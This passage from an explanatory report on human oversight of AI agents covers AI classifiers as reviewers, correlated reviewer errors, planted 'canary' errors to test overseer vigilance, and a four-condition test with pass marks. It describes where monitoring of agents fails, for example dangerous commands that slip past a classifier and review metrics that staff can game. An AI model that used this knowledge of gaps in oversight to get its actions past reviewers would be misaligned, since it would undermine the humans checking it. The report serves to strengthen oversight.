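Another option is to let software choose which results a person sees. The same paper describes an evaluation of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. To reach 76 per cent reliability, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work and 29.6 per cent of the other's, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 tasks. A company that compared only the systems' accuracy would have missed this difference in reviewing.

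Some field evidence supports using AI reviewers. Anthropic's users had fewer seriously harmful sessions with its classifier than with manual approval, although the two groups may have been doing different work. AI summaries have been tested only in small laboratory experiments, such as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues'. Mitchell and colleagues propose checking such summaries against the raw logs and using "guardian agents" to watch for signs that an overseer is failing, but they have not tested either idea.

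Adding a second reviewer often improves safety less than expected. Two people who each catch 80 per cent of errors would together catch 96 per cent if their mistakes were independent, but reviewers tend to miss the same things. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, the classifier let 116 through. The human testers refused 13.6 per cent of commands overall, so they would have refused about 16 of those 116 if their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, but they refused only six.

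Two people who review the same decision, such as airport guards checking a face match, may rely on each other. Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers and found a risk that neither would feel fully responsible. A second reviewer is probably most useful when they have different information from the first.

### Planted errors

An organisation can also insert known errors into an agent's output and count how many its overseers catch. Mitchell and colleagues call these errors "canaries" and suggest that an overseer who misses one could take a break, change tasks or be retrained. The count shows whether overseers notice mistakes, which an approval rate does not.

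Anthropic planted dangerous commands, and Dissanayake and colleagues planted silent faults, so planting errors can measure vigilance over AI agents in an experiment. No one has tested whether planting errors every week would keep overseers alert. They might learn to recognise the planted errors and pay less attention to everything else.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring overseers is workplace surveillance, and that managers could reuse the results in performance reviews. They also cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being useful once people aim for it. If a company tracks review time, staff may leave each request open for 30 seconds without reading it. Planted errors are harder to game, but the company must make sure that a planted command cannot run if somebody approves it.

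### A test of the four conditions

Sterz and colleagues set out four conditions: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. They deliberately don't specify how much of each is enough, because that depends on the context. Gaube and colleagues build on this work but ask instead whether overseers have the right information, notice it, interpret it correctly, are able to act and have a workable intervention available. They treat willingness to act, which corresponds roughly to fitting intentions, as part of being able to act, and lapses of attention as failures to notice.

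The consensus paper also judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. An organisation could use the four conditions to find weaknesses in its oversight, and the reduction in harm to decide whether the oversight is worth having.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* suggests having overseers monitor a system for a set period and recording whether they detect problems, intervene when necessary and override the right decisions. The table applies this test to a team that approves a coding agent's actions. The pass marks are illustrative because none of these papers sets any.

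| Condition | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Without warning, ask overseers to stop an agent that is deleting dummy files, sometimes from a phone | The agent stops within five seconds in 20 out of 20 attempts |
| Epistemic access | Plant 29 harmful requests early in shifts, with the usual display and workload | Overseers refuse all 29 and can say what each would have done |
| Self-control | Plant 29 more in the last hour of shifts | Overseers refuse all 29 |
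| Fitting intentions | Plant 29 more where refusing would delay an urgent job | Overseers refuse all 29 |

The team must also refuse no more than, say, 2 per cent of harmless requests, or it could pass by refusing everything.

The set size is 29 because a weaker team would be unlikely to pass by luck. If a team catches 90 per cent of harmful requests and its mistakes are independent, its chance of catching 29 in a row is 0.9 to the power of 29, slightly under 5 per cent. A pass is therefore good evidence that the true rate is above 90 per cent. The test is harsh, because a team that catches 95 per cent would pass each set only 23 per cent of the time. A company could use more planted errors and allow a few misses, but that would take longer.

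Testing overseers with planted harmful requests takes a lot of time. If harmful requests normally make up five in every 1,000, planting 29 at that rate means reviewing 5,800 requests, which takes about 48 hours at 30 seconds each. Planting them more densely would save time but might make overseers more suspicious than they are on an ordinary day. Pooling a team's results reduces how much each person has to review, but it can hide one person who misses almost everything.

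A failure in the last row may have more to do with the employer than with the overseers. Sterz and colleagues warn of conflicting roles as well as extra paperwork for overrides. For example, a manager who has to fill a vacancy with the strongest candidate is badly placed to check whether the ranking is fair. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) argues that more satisfying work could encourage the right intentions, but concedes that interface designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly.

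The company could measure how much the overseers reduce harm by running the agent on a copy of its systems, once with them and once without, and comparing the damage. It would need people who know how to design and interpret such experiments, which may be difficult for a small firm. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* does not specify how often to repeat them. A new model is a good reason to repeat them, because overseers who learned to catch the old model's mistakes may not recognise the new one's.
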